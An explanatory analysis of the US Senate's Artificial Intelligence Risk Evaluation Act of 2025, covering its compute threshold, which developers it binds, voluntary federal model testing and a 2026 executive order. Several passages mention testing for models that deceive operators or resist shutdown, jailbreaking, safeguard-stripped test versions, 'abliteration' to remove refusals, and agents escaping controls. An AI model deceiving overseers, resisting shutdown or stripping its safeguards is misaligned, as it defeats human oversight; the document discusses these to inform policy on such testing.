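# The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and mandatory AI testing by statute

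## The bill and the voluntary testing already in place

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is a U.S. Senate bill that would require developers of the largest artificial intelligence systems to take part in federal testing before releasing them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and was still there in early December 2026. The Department of Energy would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of an "advanced AI system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, would have to join the program and, if the Secretary of Energy asked, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in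 training).

A developer that did not comply could not release or sell its system, or give outsiders access to it, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill requires developers to take part in the program but does not make release depend on how a system performs, so it stops short of an approval regime, in which an agency must judge a product acceptable before anyone may sell it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

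Several of the companies that the bill has in view already let government staff test their models, and no law obliges them to.

### Frontier models and why governments test them

The testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when they are built. Models of this kind are behind chatbots and coding assistants. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy organization, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". He puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models. A moving benchmark is awkward in law because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. S. 2938 therefore counts computing operations, while the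 executive order of June 2026, discussed below, relies on a model's performance at cyber tasks, so the two may cover different models.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behavior before people outside the developer can use it. In a typical exercise, testers might ask a model to find a flaw in server software and write code that exploits it, then record how often it succeeds and how much help it needs. They can also attack the model's safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Other tests examine conduct, such as whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down.

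Testers often want a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or switched off. If the model refuses to write an exploit, they learn little about what someone could get from it by stealing its weights or using a good jailbreak. Testing this version may seem unfair to the developer, since customers will never see it, but the purpose is to measure the model's capability, which is a separate task from measuring its safeguards.

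Developers already run tests like these, but there are three reasons for a government to repeat them. First, testing can give agencies early warning. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a one-page brief on the June order, pointed to models that can find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, produce working exploits and conduct complex cyber operations with very little human input. An agency that learns of such a model some weeks early can start repairing its own networks. Second, officials with security clearances can check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons or of an adversary's methods, which a company's staff may not be allowed to see. Third, developers want to release on schedule, which gives them a motive to read ambiguous results generously.

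Some of these reasons support mandatory testing better than others. Voluntary testing can provide early warning and use classified expertise, as long as the companies with the most dangerous models take part. Developers' conflict of interest is a better argument for a legal duty, because the developer with the most to lose from a bad result is also the most likely to skip the test.

### Testing by agreement with CAISI

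The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

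The agreements give CAISI access to models before public release and provide for post-release assessment and joint research. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can participate through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

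That is substantial access for an arrangement that no statute requires, and anyone arguing for a mandate has to account for it. But NIST does not separate evaluations done before release from those done after, and its announcement gives no example of a test that changed or delayed a launch. NIST describes the product improvements that follow from the work as voluntary.

By October 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its older name remains more familiar. That month The Information reported a plan to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

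### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. One was a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

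The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company could ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The 30 days precede the planned release to those partners, which may come before the public launch. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

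The order does not penalize a developer that declines to take part, and Section 3 states that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order is also narrow in scope. Conner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which groups the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as mass job losses. The order's benchmarks concern cyber capability, which is one part of misuse. S. 2938 would cover risks from all three groups by having the Energy Department collect data on weaponization, loss of control and harm to labor markets.

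The White House has kept the framework secret, so it is hard to establish how it works in practice. An official told reporters in August that it was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for its publication, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that bigger companies received. In October two Democratic senators wrote to officials to ask what influence industry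 had had on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). On 13 October it was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Conner argues for the Center for American Progress that the framework is not voluntary in practice, based on what happened after the order. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concludes that the president now runs the functional equivalent of a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress.

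The sequence fits his reading but doesn't quite prove it. OpenAI's statement shows that the company accepted a request, but not what would have happened if it had refused. Conner also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer that has watched a competitor's models disappear from the market will probably not treat the next request as optional. If so, the voluntary system is already partly compulsory, and one effect of a statute would be to change the form of that compulsion. S. 2938 would put the duty, the ban and the fine into public law, where a company could read them in advance, although the tests themselves would be classified.

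On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, an internal team to check them and outside audits among the accord's commitments, and reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord adds to the June framework but doesn't replace it, because an auditor hired by the company is not a government tester. NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices that autumn for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation,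 as described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Agreement, contract condition and statute

A government that wants a model tested can ask the developer, make testing a condition of doing business with the government, or require it by law. Suppose a company called Larch has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software. Larch plans to release the model in a month. The company gets most of its revenue from banks and a small part from federal agencies.

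Under an agreement, Larch lets CAISI examine the model for a few weeks, perhaps with the safeguards off. If the testers find something alarming, they tell Larch, and Larch decides what to do. Larch and CAISI can arrange this quickly and change the terms as models change. The arrangement also depends on Larch's continued goodwill. If a competitor launches early and Larch decides it cannot spare the weeks, no statute stops it from releasing the model untested.

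Under a contract eligibility condition, the federal government acts as a customer and buys only from companies that have submitted their models for testing. This gives Larch a financial reason to cooperate, but it can still give up its federal sales, keep selling to banks and release the model untested. The strength of the incentive depends on how much Larch values government business, and a company that has never sold to an agency would have no such incentive.

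Under a statutory mandate, Congress imposes a duty on everyone who fits a definition. If Larch's model fell within S. 2938, Larch would have to join the Energy Department's program even if it had never had a federal customer, and it could not avoid the duty by dropping federal contracts. Releasing the model to banks without joining would be unlawful and carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A president cannot create such a duty alone. In an analysis of the June order, the legal journal Just Security observed that a mandatory permit system would need either an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block one that had neither.

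### The sponsors' reasons and their earlier framework

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by statute when the main voluntary alternative was CAISI's first two agreements. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, Hawley complained of risks that grow "unchecked and underreported" and said that testing would leave Congress and the public better informed. Blumenthal put more weight on the companies' conduct, saying they had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", often without basic testing. Both named civil liberties and labor along with security, which helps explain why the bill covers so much more than cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, a description that the sponsors shared with the outlet contrasted the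 bill with proposals for a "hands-off approach".

The bill's text only loosely matches the promise to inform the public. It would require the Energy Department to report to Congress and to the companies it tests, but not to publish results. Congress is the main audience, and the program's stated purpose is to give it evidence for later regulation.

The same senators went further in 2023, when their bipartisan framework proposed that an independent oversight body license developers of sophisticated AI models. S. 2938 would instead require tests, which might one day justify licensing. It would also give the Secretary of Energy 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and licensing requirements are among the subjects the plan must cover. The bill is more modest than its fines suggest, though a critic of licensing could fairly see it as a first step toward licensing.

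In September 2026, both senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley was also calling for legal liability. At a hearing on 30 September, he argued that AI is a product and that companies that make it recklessly should pay for the damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He rejected any role for the companies in writing the rules that govern them. Liability, unlike testing, takes effect after something has gone wrong, but both remedies rest on distrust of voluntary restraint. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, a question his bill would direct the Energy Department to help Congress answer.

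## Which systems and developers the bill covers

S. 2938 applies to a company only if its system is an "advanced artificial intelligence system" and the company is a covered developer of that system, as defined in section 3. Because both definitions are short, they are easy to apply to a large laboratory releasing its own model but hard to apply to almost anyone else.

### The wording of section 3

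In the U.S. Senate text, an advanced AI system is any AI system that "was trained using" more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Integer operations use whole numbers, and floating-point operations use numbers that can have a fractional part. Both count, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other. The bill also doesn't adjust for precision, so multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, though it costs much less to run. An "AI system" is "a particular model, program, or tool" and need not be general-purpose, so a video generator would qualify as advanced if its training used enough operations.

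A covered developer is a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system covered by the bill for commercial use across state or national borders. This includes taking steps to start a training run. The bill has no exemption for small companies, universities or nonprofits. In federal statutes the word "person" normally includes individuals as well as companies, so on a literal reading an engineer who codes part of a large model is a covered developer, and so is her employer. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably look to whoever controls the project. Companies will want more certainty than that, because the minimum fine is $1 million a day.

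The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition of "advanced AI system" by rule, and could base it on what systems can do rather than on another numerical threshold. The new definition takes effect only after the Secretary submits the rule to Congress and a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president. Most federal rules, by contrast, take effect unless Congress votes to block them. S. 2938 sets no deadline for the vote and creates no fast-track procedure, so Congress could ignore a proposal indefinitely.

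### How much computing 10^26 operations is

An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. That is about 7,900 years on a single chip, or 29 days on a cluster of 100,000.

Newer chips shorten this considerably. *Thomson* (2026), which documents the further training of existing models, calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve. It lists a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for Nvidia's B200 and, for some stages of training, an achieved fraction of 30 percent. At those values, 100,000 chips would pass the bill's compute threshold in about 17 days.

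Outsiders who don't know a developer's hardware can estimate the number of training operations from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for its V4 Pro model. Multiplying these by six gives about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, under a tenth of the bill's threshold, not counting any later stages of training.

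### Which models exceed it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, publishes most of the available estimates. The table compares some of them with the bill's threshold.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple of 10^26 | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | approximate |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | high-precision |
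| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 | high-precision |

Only the two Grok models are clearly above the bill's compute threshold. Epoch's plausible range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its own checks this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the model would be above the threshold.

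GPT-5 is a more awkward case for the sponsors. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computing in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's because the company was getting better returns from post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. If both estimates are about right, GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship model when the bill was introduced, was not an advanced AI system under the bill.

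Public estimates of the compute used to train the leading closed models of 2026 are little better than guesses, because their developers don't publish the figures. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about the first model at 10^27 operations, also notes that exact amounts are often proprietary. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and it estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the best closed models now use well over 10^26 operations in training.

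The list of covered models would also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030, which is within the program's seven years. The projection counts each base model once and excludes versions developers later make from it. The bill's phrase "substantially modifies" suggests that some of those versions would count separately, so the Energy Department could have more models to evaluate than Epoch projected.

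### Small firms that modify large models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A small firm can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and so build on someone else's 10^26 operations while adding very few of its own. The bill doesn't state whether operations accumulate when a model changes hands, but the better reading is that they do. The new system "was trained" with all of them, and Congress would have little reason to mention people who substantially modify a system if their count started again from zero. Under this reading, a ten-person company that fine-tunes such a model could owe the same duties as OpenAI.

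Whether it does would depend on the word "substantially", for which the bill provides no test. The amount of extra computing would be a poor test. The larger model in *Thomson* was an ambitious project, yet its further training took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of the bill's threshold. The same work includes a trial of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, which took 15 minutes on eight chips. A modification that a government tester would very much want to know about can therefore require very little computing. A better test would be how much the change alters the model's risks. Epoch AI describes discussions of the European Union's AI Act as moving towards that approach, which would exclude fine-tuned versions unless they significantly modify the original's risk level.

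Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, already sells full fine-tuning of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. If K3 were above the bill's threshold, both Applied Compute and its customer might count as modifying it, and the bill has no rule for dividing responsibility between them.

K3 probably falls below the threshold, though. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates 104 billion at a time, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. By the six-operations rule, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, five times the number DeepSeek reports for V4 Pro. Grok 3 would be a clearer case. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would open the model in about six months, according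 to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, and he repeated the promise in February 2026 (TechBriefly, 2026). Any firm that substantially modified Grok 3 for sale would struggle to argue that the bill didn't cover it.

### Small models distilled from large ones

Distillation is the common practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). A developer can also distill its own flagship model into a smaller, cheaper version.

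The bill doesn't seem to cover the smaller model even when it covers the larger one. The smaller model is a different "particular model", and its developer used far fewer operations to train it. The government could argue that the computing used to generate the training examples was also "used" in training, but counting it would rarely change the result. A model of K3's size needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate a token, so a trillion tokens of examples would add 2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2 percent of the bill's threshold. To cover the small model, the government would have to count the operations used to train the large one, which is a very strained reading of the text. By the same logic, a model trained on web pages written by other models would have those models' training compute added to its own.

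This gap matters because a distilled model can keep much of the capability that made the original worth testing. The gap is a little smaller when a developer distills its own covered model, because the developer is already in the program and evaluators who have studied the large model will know what to look for in the small one. An outsider that distills a competitor's model through its public interface has no such connection to the program.

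### Reinforcement learning and computing at run time

Developers now use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that score well. Because this changes the weights, it is training in any ordinary sense, and its operations should count toward the 10^26 threshold. These include operations used for failed attempts, which also affect how the weights are adjusted. A developer that stopped initial training just below the threshold could cross it during reinforcement learning, perhaps only weeks before launch.

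It is less clear whether computing power used in experiments counts toward the bill's threshold. A laboratory may run hundreds of small trials to choose a training recipe and then discard the resulting models. Epoch's estimates cover only the final run. The bill's phrase "was trained" also suggests excluding the trials, since they did not produce the system's weights.

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more computing per question, for instance to work through a problem in many intermediate steps. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, found that existing thresholds all count training and that none attaches a duty to computing at run time. S. 2938 mostly fits this pattern, because its threshold covers only systems "trained using" a certain amount of computing power. However, it defines "computing power" as the resources used to "train,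 validate, deploy, and run" AI models, so an enforcement lawyer could argue that run-time operations count too. That argument is weak given the words "trained using", and it would also have absurd results. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 10^11 operations to generate a token, so use alone would make it an advanced AI system after its quadrillionth token.

### Foreign laboratories with American users

The bill's definition of a covered developer does not require the person to be American. The bill takes its definition of "interstate or foreign commerce" from the federal firearms statute, which includes trade between a place in a state and any place outside that state. On a plain reading, Moonshot would be a covered developer if it trained a model above the bill's threshold and sold access to customers in California.

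Making Moonshot comply could be difficult. A company with no American staff or assets might ignore both the duty and the fine, and once it has published a model's weights, no order can recall them. The government would then look for a company it could enforce the law against, such as an American cloud company that hosts the model. But the release ban applies to acts by a covered developer, and a company that hosts the weights unchanged doesn't design, code, produce or modify anything. It also seems doubtful that the host "owns" the system, since Moonshot distributes K3 under a license and requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes.

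The gap has some commercial importance. The Indian Express reports that American businesses account for 30 to 46 percent of enterprise use of Chinese open-weight models on gateway platforms such as OpenRouter. A rule that binds American laboratories while American hosts freely offer foreign models would put domestic developers at a disadvantage and leave the foreign models untested. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats foreign development as an issue still to be addressed and recommends that the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight also explain how the United States could verify AI development abroad.

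### The training-run puzzle

The definitions of an advanced system and a covered developer are inconsistent about timing. A system becomes advanced when it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but a person can become a covered developer by taking steps to initiate a training run of an advanced system. On the first day of a run, the system has not yet been trained with that many operations, so it is not yet advanced.

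On a literal reading, the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster that needs 29 days to pass the threshold has no duty to take part for the first four weeks. The duty begins when the count passes 10^26 operations, whether or not the run has finished, and the reference to steps to initiate a run only helps identify the developer once the system exists. On the rival reading, a company becomes a covered developer when it sets up a run that it expects to exceed the threshold. Congress would have little reason to mention steps to initiate a run unless it wanted to reach developers early, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave words in a statute without effect.

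The difference matters because the fine applies to failure to take part in the program as well as to unlawful release. Under the early reading, a developer that did not disclose its plans could accumulate penalties from the day training began. The literal reading seems a little stronger, since a fine of this size calls for clear notice and the past tense is clear. MIRI also reads the bill as lacking any duty to disclose before training begins, and considers that a missed opportunity, along with the lack of a disclosure duty for internal use. The sponsors could settle the matter by adding "or is being trained" to the first definition or by deleting the reference to training runs from the second.

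### Counting operations or measuring capability

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before spending any money. A company planning a training run can estimate the total from how many chips it has reserved and for how long. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this with "fuzzy capability tests", on which experts can disagree. Reaching 10^26 is also so expensive that most businesses fall well outside the rule. In comments on a California report, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that thresholds help make policy proportionate and narrow, and that governments use numerical cutoffs in every other field even though nothing special happens at the exact number.

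Outsiders would find it hard to check a developer's total training compute, even though the developer could not easily dispute the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the EU, American and British arrangements and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute. S. 2938 adds to the difficulty because it lets the Secretary demand detailed information about training only from covered developers. A company that claims to be just under the threshold is claiming not to be covered, and the bill gives the Department no separate power to inspect its records.

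The more serious objection is that the number of operations only loosely predicts what a model can do. Epoch has shown that compute and benchmark performance rise together across large numbers of models. The relation is much weaker among models near the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that xAI trained Grok 4 on more initial data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

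Each year, efficiency gains allow more capable models to be trained with less computation than the threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that design changes and better training methods gave the model about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor. If that is accurate, a result that once required 10^26 operations would now need 4 × 10^25. Both this figure and the benchmarks that put K3 close to the leading American models come from Moonshot itself. Anthropic and American officials also attribute some of K3's strength to distillation from Anthropic's Fable model, and Moonshot had not publicly responded to the accusation when the weights came out. Whichever account is right, a model near the frontier has probably fallen below the threshold. K3 is not a complete outlier, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed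 ones at about four months.

Experts also disagree about how much compute makes a system dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared proposals for international AI agreements and found total-compute thresholds as low as 10^22 operations for licensing or monitoring, and from 10^24 to 10^27 for prohibition. Different aims explain some of the spread, but a factor of 1,000 between prohibitions suggests that nobody has derived the number from evidence about harm.

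The alternative is to designate models by measured capability, as the June 2026 executive order does with classified cyber benchmarks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do this in their own safety frameworks. A capability test could cover K3 or a distilled model regardless of how its developer trained it, and could exempt a huge video generator that poses little danger. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the testing requirement applies to it. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers to assess for themselves whether a current or planned model might qualify under the order, but they have to do so without seeing the classified benchmarks. That may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but it would be much harder to defend if developers faced a daily fine.

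Compute is a reasonable first filter for a mandatory program because companies can know in advance whether they must come forward, and the tests can then establish what their models do. But S. 2938 has no way to cover a model below the compute threshold that shows dangerous capabilities. More efficient training is also a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. The EU's AI Act allows its threshold to change, though not by an automatic formula. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could respond to a model like K3 only by drafting a new definition and waiting for Congress to pass it, while companies continued to download the model.

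## What developers would have to do before release

Under section 4(a) of S. 2938, a company that fits both definitions must participate in the program and supply materials on request. Section 4(b) bans release by anyone who isn't complying with section 4(a).

### Participation, materials and the release ban

The bill does not define "participate". Section 5 directs the Department to "offer" testing, even though the program is compulsory, and to give participants a formal report on the risks that evaluators find. Presumably a developer would have to register, answer questions and let evaluators test its system, but the Department would have to work out those steps.

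The duty to supply materials is more specific. Besides the code, training data and weights, the U.S. Senate text lets the Secretary ask for a system's "interface engine or other implementation" and for detailed information about its training and architecture. "Interface engine" is not a standard term and may be a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. With these materials, the Department could run its own copy of the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Evaluators who can only access a model through the developer's servers need the developer's help to do most of this.

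A developer has to hand over materials only if the Secretary asks for them and they are "necessary to carry out the program". A company might argue that evaluators don't need a copy of the weights because they can measure a model's hacking skills over a secure connection. The bill doesn't name anyone to settle such a disagreement, and the company would risk the daily fine until it was settled.

To "deploy" a system is to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and open-source release counts. The definition plainly covers publishing a model's weights. A court would probably also apply it to a chatbot, even though the weights stay on the developer's servers while customers send in their questions. A defense lawyer might argue that such a system never leaves the developer's custody, but that interpretation would exempt most commercial AI,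 including ChatGPT. Awkwardly, the broader reading would also require a developer to join the program before lending an unreleased model to an outside safety laboratory for testing, unless the words "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" exclude such loans.

### Participation is not approval

Under section 4(b), a developer is "in compliance" if it takes part in the testing program and supplies materials, even if its model does terribly in every test. The bill contains no safety criteria and gives nobody the power to grant or refuse clearance. Some early press accounts described a stricter bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and that developers would be fined for operating without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat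 Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment".

The rest of the bill supports this reading. The Secretary's plan for permanent oversight must recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements, which would make little sense if the program already certified or licensed models. In its announcement, Senator Hawley's office said only that developers would submit "product information" before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed the bill, also accurately said that developers could not deploy new models until they complied with the act's requirements. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that, unlike this act, includes a power to stop a release.

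Some critics think the distinction matters little in practice. In *Review*, a post on a chemical facility security blog, Coyle (2025) accepts that the bill gives the Department no regulatory oversight of developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties is "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

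Coyle is right that this is regulation, because a law that requires companies to hand over specified information and bans sales by those that refuse regulates them even if it sets no standard for their products. His claim that nothing in the bill prohibits the Department from going further is less convincing, because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate. The only rule that S. 2938 expressly lets the Secretary propose is a new definition of an advanced AI system, which Congress would have to approve.

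Whether Ball is right depends on how the Department behaves. Suppose Larch, whose model is good at finding flaws in banking software, is ready to launch. The Secretary asks for its training data, and Larch delivers it. A week later the Secretary asks for records of the whole training process, and then for the code again in a different format. Larch is out of compliance each time until it answers, and the bill doesn't limit the number of requests. Larch could sue, arguing that the materials are not "necessary", but it might miss its launch by months. So although the Secretary has no veto, a determined official could delay a release by making repeated requests.

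### Releases before the program exists and models already on sale

S. 2938 specifies no effective date, so it would take effect on enactment, and the Department would then have 90 days to create the program. Until the program existed, no developer could participate in it, and on a strict reading none could lawfully release an advanced system. That would amount to a moratorium of up to three months, or longer if the Department were late. Courts are reluctant to read a law as requiring the impossible, so the duty to participate would more likely begin when the program does, which would make a release on day 40 lawful. But a company's lawyers might hesitate to rely on this reading, because fines for the full 90 days would come to at least $90 million. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that states when the duty begins.

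The bill has no exemption for models already on the market. Grok 4 is clearly above the compute threshold, and each day that xAI provides access to it would probably count as deployment. xAI would have to join the program or withdraw the model.

The ban could not undo the release of a model whose weights were already public before the law existed. If the developer still owns the model and it is for commercial use, the developer would have to take part and supply materials, so the Department could at least study it.

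### Bad results and testing backlogs

Suppose that Larch joins the program, and evaluators find that its model deceives its operators and can help an attacker break into banks' payment systems. The Department sends Larch a report on these risks and recommends safeguards. Under S. 2938, Larch could lawfully release the model unchanged the next morning, because it took part and supplied what the Secretary asked for. The Secretary could warn Congress or ask other agencies to use their own powers, such as the export controls the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

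If a second bill also passed, the report might still expose Larch to a legal risk that S. 2938 alone does not create. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced that bill, which covers hacking by AI agents, in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. A developer that had received a federal report describing those capabilities would struggle to claim it didn't know about them, at least if the court could see the classified parts.

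A backlog would be a more ordinary problem, and a likely one. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, and Coyle points out that the bill provides no new funding. Suppose evaluators can test one model a month and Larch is tenth in line. If "participate" means completing the tests, Larch has to wait most of a year to release its model, which amounts to an unintended ban. If it means enrolling and cooperating, Larch can release the model before anyone has tested it.

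The second result fits the text better. Section 4(a) imposes duties only on the developer, and Larch has done everything in its power. Nothing in the bill requires the Department to finish an evaluation before release, or even to start one. Strictly, a developer only has to be available for testing before release, which is a large gap in a bill that its supporters present as mandatory testing. A fixed testing period, like the one of up to 30 days in the June 2026 executive order, would deal with both backlogs and repeated requests, because evaluators would have guaranteed time to work and the developer would know when it could launch.

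### Models that stay inside the company

The release ban doesn't apply when a developer uses a model only for its own programming and research, because use without outside access is not deployment. This is true however capable the model is.

In MIRI's November 2025 assessment, a member of its governance team, giving personal views, criticized both this gap and the one before training, arguing that a superintelligent system would threaten everyone before its developer deployed it, even internally. The reviewer otherwise liked the bill, writing that "overall, it looks great to me", and praised its requirement of disclosure before deployment, its focus on loss of control and superintelligence, and the precedent of imposing even small costs on AI development when necessary.

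The complaint is correct about automatic disclosure, but the Secretary may have more power over internal models than it suggests. A company that sells one advanced system is already a covered developer. Section 4(a) lists materials that a request "may include", so the list is not exhaustive. The Secretary could plausibly ask about an unreleased model because the program has to help Congress judge whether AI systems could escape human control. The company would reply that the listed items all concern the system that brought it into the program. The Secretary's argument seems somewhat stronger, but the Secretary can use it only if they know the internal model exists, and the company has no duty to mention it.

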